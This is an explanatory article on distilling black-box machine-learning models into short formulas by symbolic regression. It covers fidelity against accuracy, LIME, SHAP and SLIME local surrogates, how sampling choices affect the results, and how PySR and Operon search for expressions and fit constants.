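# Interpreting machine-learning models with sparse symbolic regression

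## Black-box models and the formulas that stand in for them

Symbolic regression is a computer search for a mathematical expression that fits given data, covering both the expression's structure and its numerical constants. Scientists mostly apply it to measurements, but it works just as well on a trained machine-learning model. They run the model on many inputs, record the outputs, and search for a short formula that computes the outputs from the inputs. Such a formula is a surrogate (some papers say "metamodel"), meaning a simpler model fitted to the outputs of another model, and the process is called distillation. "Sparse" means that the formula must have few terms and use few input variables, which the field calls features, because a formula with hundreds of terms is about as hard to read as the model it came from.

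The model being interpreted is a black box. *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) uses the term strictly, for a model that an analyst can evaluate at any input without knowing anything about its internal structure. A neural network whose weights can all be inspected does not meet this definition, but in practice analysts treat it as a black box too, because nobody can read a prediction rule off a few million weights.

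### Why anyone would want the formula

The clearest reason to replace a black-box model with a formula comes from medicine, where, as Alaa and van der Schaar note, some clinical guidelines require a prognostic model to be an explicit equation. They trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees, on the records of 2,000 British breast-cancer patients. It ranked the patients' five-year risk of death better than PREDICT, the equation most doctors then used. XGBoost scored 0.833 and PREDICT 0.762, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A guideline committee would not accept hundreds of added trees as an equation. It might accept a formula fitted to the trees' output, but that formula would match their accuracy only to the extent that it reproduced their predictions.

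Physicists have a different motive. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) observe in *SymTorch* that interpretability in physics means concise equations, and that good ones are deliberately inexact. F = ma leaves out drag and relativity because the extra terms would hurt readability more than they would improve accuracy. A short formula can also run faster than the network it replaces.

An obvious objection to distilling a formula from a black box is that one could train a readable model in the first place. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, distinguish models that are readable by design from after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, and they warn that an explanation may not reflect what the original model does. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, raise a further difficulty, the "Rashomon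 effect". For many tasks, several models predict almost equally well while relying on different features. A formula distilled from one of them describes only that model, and another equally accurate model might yield a formula with different variables. Distillation therefore has little to offer where a readable model performs well enough. It makes sense when people already rely on the black box and want to know what it computes, or when searching for a formula directly on the raw data fails.

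### Fitting the model is not fitting the data

Suppose an analyst has a black-box model f and the table of features x and true labels y it was trained on. Direct symbolic regression looks for a formula g with g(x) close to y, while distillation looks for one with g(x) close to the model's predictions f(x).

Fitting a formula to a trained model is often easier than fitting one to the original data. Unlike noisy labels, a model's output is normally the same every time for the same input, and the analyst can query the model as often as the computing budget allows, including where no data exist. Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten data points, with a penalty for violating a known physical equation. The networks then generated extra points for the formula search, which recovered the exact solutions. A network can also split the search into smaller ones. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and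 colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, give the example of a law made of two nested functions. If finding each function alone means trying a billion candidates, searching for both together means trying 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network learns the two functions in separate parts, the analyst can fit them one at a time and try only two billion candidates in total.

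A formula fitted to a model's predictions also reproduces the model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues recount an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers (the kind of network behind language models) on the motions of planets. The transformers made accurate predictions, but when the experimenters ran symbolic regression on those predictions, they got force laws that differed from one sample to the next instead of Newton's law of gravitation. This is a failure if the goal is to find the law of gravity, but it is the main result if the goal is to learn what the transformer had learned.

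### Fidelity and accuracy

That experiment turns on a distinction that is easy to lose. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model it stands for. Accuracy is how closely it matches the true labels. Both usually come as an R², and the two formulas differ only in what g has to match:

Fidelity: R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Accuracy: R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

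Here f̄ is the model's average output and ȳ is the average label. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and negative values mean worse. Both numbers also depend on which inputs are included in the sum. For fidelity, the inputs come from the query distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the analyst feeds to the black box.

Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020), in *Learning outside the Black-Box*, report all the relevant comparisons for two kinds of black box, a plain neural network and a support vector machine (an older type of classifier and regressor), on five public data sets. Three of their ten cases, averaged over five random splits of the data:

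| Black box and data | Black box against labels | Formula against black box (fidelity) | Formula against labels (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, wine quality | 0.179 | 0.964 | 0.179 |
| Neural network, energy efficiency of buildings | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.918 |
| Support vector machine, concrete strength | 0.676 | 0.971 | 0.623 |

In the wine row, the formula reproduces the network almost perfectly (0.964), but the network accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in wine quality. Because the network predicts quality poorly, an accurate description of it explains little about what makes a good wine.

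A formula with high fidelity to its black box has similar accuracy. By the triangle inequality, their root-mean-square errors against the labels can differ by at most the root-mean-square gap between their predictions. A formula with low fidelity can be more or less accurate than the network. Cranmer and colleagues found that some of their extracted expressions did better than the network on data unlike the training data. Whether such a difference is a defect depends on whether the goal is to understand the network or the system it models.

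### A small function to keep in mind

Take the function

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃,

with three independent features, each spread uniformly between −1 and 1. Imagine that a neural network has learned this function exactly and that the formula is hidden inside it. An analyst can send in the input (0.5, −0.8, 0.5) and get back −0.1, and can do this as many times as they like, but sees only numbers.

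A search program handles the formula as an expression tree rather than a line of text. Operations are at the tree's inner nodes, and features or constants are at its leaves. Koza (1994), in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, used the same representation for whole computer programs. For f, the top node is a plus sign. Its right branch multiplies 0.2 by x₃. Its left branch is a second plus sign, which joins two products; one multiplies 2 by x₁, and the other multiplies x₂ by the product of 3 and x₁. The tree has seven leaves and six operations, for a total of thirteen nodes.

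The node count is the usual measure of an expression's size, or complexity. PySR, the open-source search program on which Tan and colleagues build, uses this measure by default. The count depends on how the function is written. Rewriting f as x₁(2 + 3x₂) + 0.2x₃, for example, gives it eleven nodes without changing its outputs.

A search normally returns several formulas, because a longer one can nearly always fit a bit better. The useful ones form the Pareto front: the expressions for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. In distillation, "accurate" here means close to the black box. With addition and multiplication as the only operations, the front for f includes these:

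- 2x₁, with three nodes and a fidelity R² of 0.57
- x₁(2 + 3x₂), with seven nodes and 0.994
- x₁(2 + 3x₂) + 0.2x₃, with eleven nodes and exactly 1

Most people would choose the seven-node formula on grounds of parsimony, the preference for the simpler of two expressions that fit about equally well. That formula is a very good surrogate for the network, but it omits x₃, which does affect the network's output.

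Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, name three things that can be read off such a formula: how much each feature matters for a given prediction, what functional form the model has, and which features interact. Feature importance is a number for how much an input contributes to the output, and it must be defined before it can be interpreted. The simplest starting point is the partial effect, the partial derivative of the expression with respect to one feature. For x₃ it is 0.2 everywhere. For x₁ it is 2 + 3x₂, which varies with x₂ from −1 to 5 and changes sign at x₂ = −2/3.

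That is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature changes with the value of another. Marcinkevičs and Vogt define a function without interactions as additively separable if it is a sum of functions, one for each feature, such as u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃). The function f cannot be written this way, because its term 3x₁x₂ makes the slope along x₁ depend on x₂, which cannot happen in such a sum.

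### Scores for one prediction at a time

The best-known ways of explaining a black box produce a list of scores for a single prediction, not a formula for the whole model.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a black box near one input. It samples nearby inputs, queries the black box on them, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the results. Features with large coefficients are treated as important for that prediction. The random sampling is one reason to treat these explanations with caution, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting adds uncertainty of its own.

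SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead divides the prediction among the features. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, typically the average output (*The Explanation Game*, 2019). Each score is a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. It is the average change in the model's expected output when a feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one by one. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies three natural axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof doesn't settle how to define the model's output when some features are unknown, and that the scores depend on this definition.

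For the hidden function at the input (0.5, −0.8, 0.5), a local linear fit gives the coefficients −0.4, 1.5 and 0.2. SHAP, with unknown features averaged over their range, gives 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1, which add up to the output of −0.1. The two values for x₁ have opposite signs, but both are correct. Raising x₁ slightly from 0.5 lowers the output. But learning that x₁ is 0.5 raises the expected output by 1 if x₂ is unknown and lowers it by 0.2 if x₂ is known, which averages to 0.4. Neither list shows that x₁ and x₂ interact. One can calculate both lists from the formula at any input. Alaa and van der Schaar treat LIME as the special case that keeps only the first-order terms of the formula's Taylor expansion.

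Comparisons between formulas and scores need some care for the same reason. Crabbe and colleagues treated a linear function with known weights as a black box and tested how well each method recovered the weights. LIME and SHAP both had an average squared error of 0.66, while their formula had an error of 0.02. The comparison is unfair to SHAP, at least, because for a linear function with independent features, the SHAP score is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so it would equal the weight only by accident.

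Their other example is more convincing. In the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool of medical statistics, a patient's risk is a baseline multiplied by exp(b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d). Let s be the weighted sum in the exponent. Near s = 0, the best straight-line approximation to the exponential is 1 + s. At s = 0.1 it gives 1.1, close to the true factor of 1.105, but at s = 2 it gives 3 when the true factor is 7.4, and at s = −2 it gives −1, which would make the risk negative. A new line can be fitted at s = 2, but its coefficients are 7.4 times as large, for the same features in the same model. The exponential formula shows directly that each one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, which no collection of these lines shows, even though each is accurate near the point where it was fitted.

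This thought experiment favors symbolic regression because its black box happens to be a short expression, which many black boxes are not. Tan and colleagues concede that symbolic regression may struggle to describe a very complex component globally. For such cases they recommend a compromise called SLIME, which fits a formula instead of a line, but still only around one point.

### From breeding programs to distilling networks

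Symbolic regression is older than any of these explanation methods. Koza described genetic programming in a 1992 book and in the 1994 article. In this method, a computer evolves a population of expression trees by keeping the ones that fit best and swapping branches between them. One of his demonstrations recovered the exchange equation of monetary economics from noisy data.

Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) made the idea famous outside computer science. They filmed pendulums and sliding masses and fed the tracked motion to a search program, which returned a short list of about ten equations for each system. These included the energy law of the chaotic double pendulum, which took about 30 hours to find on 32 processor cores. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had no prior knowledge of physics, but Hillar and Sommer (2012) questioned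 this claim in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. The original article also gives some grounds for doubt, because the choice of input variables influenced the kind of law the search found. With positions it found geometric constraints, with velocities it tended towards energy laws, and with accelerations towards equations of motion.

The work above fitted formulas to measurements. In 2019, Alaa and van der Schaar fitted them to trained models instead, using a flexible family of functions that they tuned by gradient descent. Crabbe and colleagues followed in 2020 with shorter formulas. That same year, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks with separate internal parts and fitted a formula to each part, rather than to the whole network. They recovered known force laws and found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter. In 2026, Tan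 and colleagues released SymTorch, which fits formulas to the parts of models built in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. They still describe this approach, called symbolic distillation, as underexplored.

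## Choosing what to approximate and where to sample it

A symbolic regression program works only from a table of queries to the black-box model. Each row holds the feature values the analyst sent in and the output that came back. In building this table, before the search starts, the analyst decides which function the formula will describe and over which inputs it has to match.

### The whole model, one point or one part

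The most ambitious target is the whole model. Crabbe and colleagues aimed at it by minimizing the squared gap between the black box f and the formula g, averaged over the distribution F of the features:

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dF(x)

Common inputs dominate this average, so a formula can be badly wrong on rare inputs and barely affect it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes worse problems when one global model covers a mixed population. The model can describe an average case that matches no actual subgroup, and a trend across the whole population can run opposite to the trend within each group. The paper discusses models of data, but a formula fitted to a black box's outputs can have the same problems.

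An analyst can approximate a whole model, even one with many parameters, by restricting its inputs. Tan and colleagues treated Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, as a function of two numbers. They prompted it to add pairs of three-digit numbers, extracted the number from each reply and ran symbolic regression on the results. The candidates included the correct formula, x₀ + x₁, but the best-scoring one had small extra terms, which they interpreted as systematic errors. That formula describes only the model's answers to three-digit sums under that prompt.

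A local surrogate such as LIME's only has to match the model near one input. This is often all users need, and *Interpretable Local Explanations Through Genetic Programming* (2024) cites research in which users found local explanations more acceptable than attempts to explain an entire model. An analyst can also approximate a single internal component of a network, using recordings of its inputs and outputs.

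*Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a method between local and global approximation. It uses a decision tree to divide the input space into regions and fits a simple model without interactions to the black box's outputs in each. If the running example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃, is divided at x₂ = 0, the best linear formula is 3.5x₁ + 0.2x₃ where x₂ is positive and 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₃ where it is negative. The difference between the two x₁ slopes reflects the interaction. Together the two formulas reach an R² of 0.89, against 0.57 for a single linear formula.

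The analyst also has to choose which output to record. A classifier can return a class label or a probability, and class labels jump between values. Crabbe and colleagues warn that their continuous formulas may not suit class labels unless the analyst switches to probabilities. When there are several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of each one separately.

### Where the queries go

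A fidelity score means little without the query distribution used to compute it. The earlier scores for the running example assumed queries spread evenly over the full range of every feature. Suppose instead that the analyst has only records in which x₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The factor 2 + 3x₂ then varies only from 2 to 2.3, so the interaction has little effect, and the formula 2.15x₁ reaches an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.56 over the full range. Even with seven nodes, 2.15x₁ + 0.2x₃, which omits the interaction, scores 0.998 on these records, while x₁(2 + 3x₂) scores 0.991, although the second formula is far better over the full range.

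The obvious source of queries is the training data, or held-out data of the same kind. But when features move together, these data may not distinguish between different formulas. If x₂ equals x₁ in every record, then x₁(2 + 3x₁), x₁(2 + 3x₂), x₂(2 + 3x₁) and x₂(2 + 3x₂) give identical outputs on those records and have seven nodes each. The search therefore can't use accuracy or size to choose between them, even though only two contain an interaction.

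Uniform sampling draws each feature independently across its range, so it includes points where the four formulas differ. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for example, they give 5, −1, −5 and 1. But if a real network was trained only on records with x₂ = x₁, its output at that point could be almost anything, and a formula fitted to such points partly describes arbitrary extrapolation.

How much this matters depends on what else constrains the network. Tan and colleagues trained one of their networks on ten points from a damped oscillator and the physical equation governing it. The points all came from roughly the first third of the time interval, but the penalty for violating the equation covered all of it. Tan and colleagues then queried the network at 5,000 uniformly drawn times. The search returned e^(−2.000t) cos(−19.625t), with exactly the right damping and a frequency close to the true 19.90.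 A network of the same design trained without the penalty could not extrapolate the oscillation, so querying it uniformly would have produced mostly wrong values.

As an intermediate option, Crabbe and colleagues fitted their formulas to mixtures of training points. A mixture of records a and b is λa + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1. If a and b are independent draws, mixing shrinks every variance and covariance by the same factor (two thirds, when λ is uniform), so the correlations between features don't change. Mixtures also stay inside the region the data span, but they can land in empty parts of it. For example, if x₂ = x₁² in the data, the midpoint of (−1, 1) and (1, 1) is (0, 1), far from the real point (0, 0). Crabbe and colleagues measured fidelity on held-out real records, so their scores don't depend on how well the formula did on such mixtures.

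Samples for local surrogates are usually generated by adding Gaussian noise to the input of interest. Adding noise to each feature independently ignores correlations, though small steps tend to produce more realistic inputs than uniform sampling does. Software usually codes categories as columns of zeros and ones, so noise can change a 1 for "married" to 0.8, which doesn't correspond to any category. LIME's default avoids this by replacing feature values with ones drawn from the training distribution, 5,000 times according to *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026). The combinations may still be unrealistic even though each value is realistic by itself.

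Queries can also take a lot of resources. A talk at the statistics conference ENBIS (2025) proposed choosing LIME's queries by optimal experimental design, a method for getting the most information from a limited number of observations.

### How large a neighbourhood

Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, in *MASALA*, show how hard it is to set the size of the region around a point, and argue that a single size for all inputs is inadequate. The running example shows why the choice matters. Around (0.5, −0.8, 0.5), the function is a line with slopes −0.4, 1.5 and 0.2, plus three times the product of the steps in x₁ and x₂. If the steps are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the best line has

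R² = 2.45 / (2.45 + 9s²).

That is 0.99 at s = 0.05, where a linear explanation looks complete, and 0.87 at s = 0.2, where including the product could improve the fit. An analyst who wants to find local interactions therefore needs to sample widely enough to detect them.

### SLIME step by step

Fong and Motani proposed SLIME, short for Supralocal Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, in 2025. Tan and colleagues built it into their SymTorch software, and SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)*, a tutorial, sets out the procedure:

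1. Choose the input x* to explain and find its J nearest neighbours in the real data.
2. Draw N synthetic points from a Gaussian centred on x*. Its default variance is half that of the neighbours, so J controls the size of the region.
3. Run the black box on all J + N points.
4. Search for the formula s with the smallest weighted error:

Σ π(z) (f(z) − s(z))² over synthetic points + M Σ (f(z) − s(z))² over neighbours

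The weight π(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) shrinks with distance from x*, as in LIME. M sets how much the real neighbours count. The two changes from LIME are the formula and the inclusion of these neighbours, which gives the search some points with realistic combinations of features.

The software's defaults are J = 10, M = 1 and no synthetic points. Ten rows are very few for a search that can adjust both structure and constants, so anyone using SLIME should raise these numbers.

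In the tutorial's demonstration, a network learns to separate two interleaved spirals and classifies 99.75% of the points correctly. The search around one input used 50 neighbours and 10,000 synthetic points, and its candidates included a five-node rule that predicts class 1 whenever the first coordinate exceeds 5.84. The search selected a longer rule with zero error, in which that threshold shifts with the cosine of the second coordinate. As expected, both rules are useless for the rest of the spiral. The neighbourhood was also easy to approximate, since a constant prediction of 0.9994 had a mean squared error below 0.0006.

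### SLIME against LIME

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME and LIME on eight public tabular data sets, six for classification and two for regression. For each data set, they trained a small neural network, picked five inputs at random and fitted both surrogates around each input. SLIME used 500 synthetic points and between 10 and 100 real neighbours, depending on the size of the data set. LIME used its library's default settings. They then tested how well each surrogate predicted the network's output on 500 new points drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as SLIME's synthetic points.

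For classification, their headline measure is the KL divergence between the surrogate's class probabilities and the network's, which is zero when the two agree. They computed it only at x* itself. Their appendix also gives a cross-entropy for the neighbourhood, weighted towards points near x*. Averaging their five inputs per data set gives these figures, where lower is better:

| Data set | KL at x*, LIME | KL at x*, SLIME | Cross-entropy nearby, LIME | Cross-entropy nearby, SLIME |
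|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Wine | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 0.33 |
| Breast cancer | 1.03 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| German credit | 1.32 | 0.00 | 2.11 | 0.51 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 3.72 |

On KL divergence, SLIME did better at 27 of the 30 inputs, tied at two and did worse at one. This is limited evidence of a better explanation, because a constant equal to the network's output at x* would score a perfect zero without showing how the features matter.

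Cross-entropy is the fairer test because it covers the neighbourhood. On that measure, SLIME beat LIME at 24 inputs, tied at two and lost at four. Three of the losses were on Adult, the data set with the most features (108). SLIME's average cross-entropy on Adult is far worse than LIME's, mainly because one formula scored 15.94 where LIME scored 1.17, although Tan and colleagues write that SLIME outperforms LIME on every predictive metric they measured.

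For regression, the appendix lists a weighted R² for each of ten inputs. LIME's values range from −74.08 to 0.69, and SLIME's from −0.74 to 0.81. SLIME's R² was higher at all ten inputs, but it was negative at four of them, which means its formula predicted the neighbourhood worse than a constant would have.

### Better formulas or better sampling?

A more flexible surrogate has a built-in advantage on measures like these. Any linear function can be written with addition and multiplication, so the best formula of unlimited length fits the sampled points at least as well as the best linear function. In practice, searches limit formula length, and the advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. A full linear function takes 33 nodes for 8 features and 433 for the 108 features in Adult, which is far more than any formula in the appendix uses.

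But linearity can't explain an R² of −74. A least-squares line with an intercept never scores below zero on the points used to fit it, and with 500 points and eight features it should rarely score far below zero on new points drawn the same way. LIME's lines did so badly because they were fitted to different points. By default, LIME samples far beyond the neighbourhood and relies on distance weights to make the fit local. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that the default weights (width ¾√n for n features) are too broad to make it truly local. *FAT Forensics* (2019) notes that LIME also sorts feature values into bins by default, which makes its surrogate hard to compare with one that uses the raw values. Tan and colleagues in effect compared a line fitted to a broad region with a formula fitted to the narrow region where they tested both.

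By the same reasoning, an ordinary line fitted to the test neighbourhood would probably have done better than SLIME in the four cases where SLIME's score is negative. The weighting may partly explain this. If the noise has variance σ² in each of d features, a synthetic point has an average weight of 3^(−d/2). For the California housing data, with eight features, that is 1/81, so all 500 synthetic points together count for about as much as six of the 100 real neighbours. The search therefore mostly fits the real neighbours, while the test uses only synthetic points.

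Shrestha and colleagues separated the effect of where samples are drawn from the effect of the surrogate's form by comparing three methods: LIME, LEMON (which keeps the linear surrogate but samples directly from the neighbourhood) and their own HF-LIME (which samples as LEMON does but fits a spline made of joined straight pieces). Across five data sets, three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood widths, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling directly from the neighbourhood rather than from replacing the linear surrogate.

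The extra gain from a more flexible surrogate varied widely. For a random forest on the diabetes data, at the narrowest width, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. For a neural network on the same data at LIME's default width, they were 0.242, 0.145 and 0.139, so HF-LIME's splines improved very little on LEMON's line. For the neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width, the splines did worse than the line, with an error of 0.287 against 0.228. So a more flexible surrogate does not always have a lower error on fresh points. SLIME's benchmark would be much more informative if it included a LEMON-style line for comparison.

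Other recent work also favours nonlinear local surrogates, though mostly without a free search over formulas. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* gives each feature a line that can change slope at the input being explained, and reports higher fidelity and stability than LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses decision trees with softened splits and reports consistently higher fidelity than LIME's usual surrogates. The work most similar to SLIME is *Intepretable Local Explanations Through Genetic Programming* (2024), which evolved its explanations and matched the fidelity of the best existing methods with fewer features in each.

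That last result matters because an explanation must be interpretable as well as faithful to the model. The SymTorch tutorial claims that SLIME loses no interpretability compared with LIME. This is plausible for one of the California housing formulas, −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅, but hard to believe for the Adult formula with the cross-entropy of 15.94, because that formula combines ten features inside a reciprocal.

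An explanation may also change when the points around an input are resampled. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure this by repeating the sampling around one input and checking how similar the resulting lists of feature weights are. Tan and colleagues report no such figure for SLIME, whose formula may differ in many ways between runs because the search can change its whole structure. *SLISEMAP* (2022) points out that even several simple local models can explain the same data point about equally well. An analyst can check SLIME's stability by running it again with new synthetic points and comparing the partial effects at x*, since two formulas that look quite different may still have nearly the same slopes there.

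## Evolutionary search for expressions

Once the analyst has a table of queries and outputs, they need a program to find a formula that fits it. The usual choice is genetic programming, Koza's method of evolving expression trees, and PySR is a modern version of it. Cranmer (2023) describes PySR's algorithm, which repeatedly evolves, simplifies and optimises expressions, in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*.

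### One run of PySR

PySR starts with several populations of random trees, which evolve in parallel and, at first, independently. *DeepPySR* (Chen, Vinsen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 populations of 200 trees each.

To evolve a population, the program picks a few of its trees at random and compares them in a tournament. The tree with the best score (its error plus a small penalty for size) wins with probability p, the runner-up with probability p(1 − p), and so on. With p = 0.9, the top three trees have chances of 90%, 9% and 0.9%, so the program usually selects good trees but occasionally selects weaker ones. It copies the winner, changes the copy at random and puts it in the population in place of the oldest tree. Because the program removes the oldest tree rather than the worst, even a good tree is eventually removed, and its line survives only if its descendants keep winning tournaments.

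The random change is usually a mutation of one tree. The program may change a constant slightly, replace addition with multiplication, insert a new operation, delete a branch, or replace the whole tree with a new one. Less often, it performs a crossover, which swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another.

After many such steps, the program simplifies the trees, for instance by merging 1 + 1 into 2. Cranmer does this only occasionally, because a redundant expression can be a useful intermediate step. For example, x₁x₂ − x₁x₂ equals zero, but changing one leaf turns it into x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, which would take many mutations to build from 0. The program then tunes the constants in some of the trees with a numerical optimiser. Finally, it replaces a few members of each population with copies of the best trees from other populations, a step called migration.

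PySR keeps a hall of fame, which holds the most accurate expression found so far at each complexity. An expression stays there even if its descendants die out. The PySR documentation shows a hall of fame for 100 data points with five features, generated from x₀² + 2.5382 cos(x₃) − 0.5. The best three-node expression was x₀², with a mean squared error of 3.44. Adding cos(x₃) reduced the error to 1.37 at six nodes, and giving the cosine a coefficient reduced it to 0.25 at eight. The ten-node expression had no error. PySR wrote it as (cos(x₃) − 0.197) × 2.538 + x₀², so a reader has to multiply out the bracket to find the −0.5.

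### From 2x₁ to x₁(2 + 3x₂)

The running example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃, shows what mutations can do and where they stop making progress. Suppose a population already contains 2x₁. One mutation replaces the leaf 2 with 2 + x₂. Another replaces the new leaf x₂ with x₂ times a randomly drawn constant, say 0.7.

| Expression | Nodes | Mean squared error | Fidelity R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 3 | 1.013 | 0.57 |
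| x₁(2 + x₂) | 5 | 0.458 | 0.80 |
| x₁(2 + 0.7x₂) | 7 | 0.601 | 0.74 |
| x₁(2 + 3x₂) | 7 | 0.013 | 0.994 |

The third expression has the right structure but is longer and less accurate than its parent. PySR can accept such a mutant into the population, but the mutant will lose most tournaments against its parent until its constant changes from 0.7 to 3. Crossover could avoid this problem if another tree, even one that is poor overall, contained the branch 3x₂. Replacing the x₂ in x₁(2 + x₂) with that branch would produce the last expression in one step.

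### Why constants need their own optimiser

For any expression of the form x₁(a + bx₂), the mean squared error in this example is

(a − 2)²/3 + (b − 3)²/9 + 0.013.

That is a smooth bowl with its bottom at a = 2 and b = 3. Newton's method uses the bowl's slope and curvature to reach the bottom in one step. BFGS, the kind of optimiser PySR uses, estimates the curvature as it goes and needs a few steps. A program that drew both constants at random between −5 and 5 would land within 0.05 of both correct values once in 10,000 tries, and each additional constant would make that a hundred times rarer.

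Early genetic programming had to give each tree random constants at the start and rely on evolution to combine them into better ones, as Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli (2026) recount in *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression*. This was slow and tended to bloat the trees, since the easiest way to produce a constant such as 3 may be to add up smaller numbers.

Fitting the constants also changes which structures survive. Billa and colleagues cite benchmarks in which poorly fitted expressions stayed artificially short, because an extra constant adds nodes but barely improves the fit if nothing tunes it. In the example from the table above, a search without an optimiser will prefer x₁(2 + x₂) to the longer x₁(2 + 0.7x₂) and drop the correct structure.

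Good fitting can make a wrong but flexible structure look right, because the optimiser has adjusted it to the particular rows in the table. Billa and colleagues propose splitting the rows into subsets with different feature distributions, fitting the constants separately on each subset and scoring the expression at the average of the fitted values. A correct expression should get about the same constants on every subset, so averaging them should barely affect its score. On synthetic benchmarks and ten real data sets, this method recovered the true functions more often than fitting all the rows together, and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and size.

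But a wrong structure doesn't always get a worse score. Suppose we fit the expression cx₁ in the running example after splitting the rows by the sign of x₂. As in the earlier split, the interaction makes the best c 3.5 in one half and 0.5 in the other. Their average is 2, the same value we get by fitting all the rows together, so the score doesn't change. An analyst looking for interactions would learn more from the separate constants than from their average.

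### Operon and its scaling coefficients

Operon, another widely used program, relies on constant fitting even more heavily. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, describe how it expands each tree before scoring it. It adds an offset and a scaling factor at the top, attaches a coefficient to every feature and treats any constants already in the tree as adjustable. The bare expression x₁ + x₁x₂, which has five nodes and no constants at all, becomes

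w₀ + a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₁ · w₃x₂).

Operon then fits all five numbers at once by non-linear least squares, so the evolutionary search only has to find which features to multiply together. Here the best fit has w₀ = 0, aw₁ = 2 and aw₂w₃ = 3, which gives the expression 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂.

The fitting method is the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. Let r be the list of errors on all the rows, and J the table of their derivatives with respect to the constants. Each step chooses the change Δ in the constants that minimises

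‖r + JΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖².

The first part is the squared error the formula would have if it were linear in its constants. The second, the λ term, discourages large steps, for which that approximation is poor. It also ensures that the algorithm has a unique step to take. In the example, the data determine only three quantities, w₀, aw₁ and aw₂w₃, but there are five constants, so infinitely many choices fit equally well. Billa and colleagues note that evolution often generates such redundant constants and that they make fitting slower and less reliable. They can also mislead the reader, since a coefficient of 40 on a feature says little about its effect if a factor of 0.05 elsewhere cancels most of it.

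In the version Aldeia and de França describe, mutation and crossover work on the original tree, without the added nodes. Operon can also write fitted constants back into a tree so that its offspring inherit them and later mutations start from a well-tuned parent. Kunjir, Popova and colleagues (2026) used this option in *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression*.

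### What the settings rule out

Library methods add up terms from a list that the analyst writes in advance. PySR is less restricted, but it can only return expressions that fit its operators and size limit. With a maximum of six nodes, the best expression it could return for the running example is x₁(2 + x₂), however long it ran.

Cox, Grundler and Li (2026) give a realistic example of such choices in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*. Their black box was a simulation of colliding gold nuclei with two inputs: X, a ratio of particle cross sections, and K, the stiffness of nuclear matter. They wanted formulas for how protons flow out of the collision. They allowed the four arithmetic operations and the second, third and fourth powers, with at most 20 nodes. They also limited nesting (which operators may appear inside others). For instance, a fourth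 power could not contain another power, and no combination of powers could exceed the eighth.

These formulas predicted the flow well. When Cox and colleagues instead predicted K from the flow, neural networks consistently did better than formulas of this kind. Some of the networks' outputs had ripples that a sine could describe but low-order rational functions could not, at least without dividing by zero somewhere. The lack of a sine in the formulas may explain the gap, though Cox and colleagues also suspect that the flow doesn't contain enough information about K.

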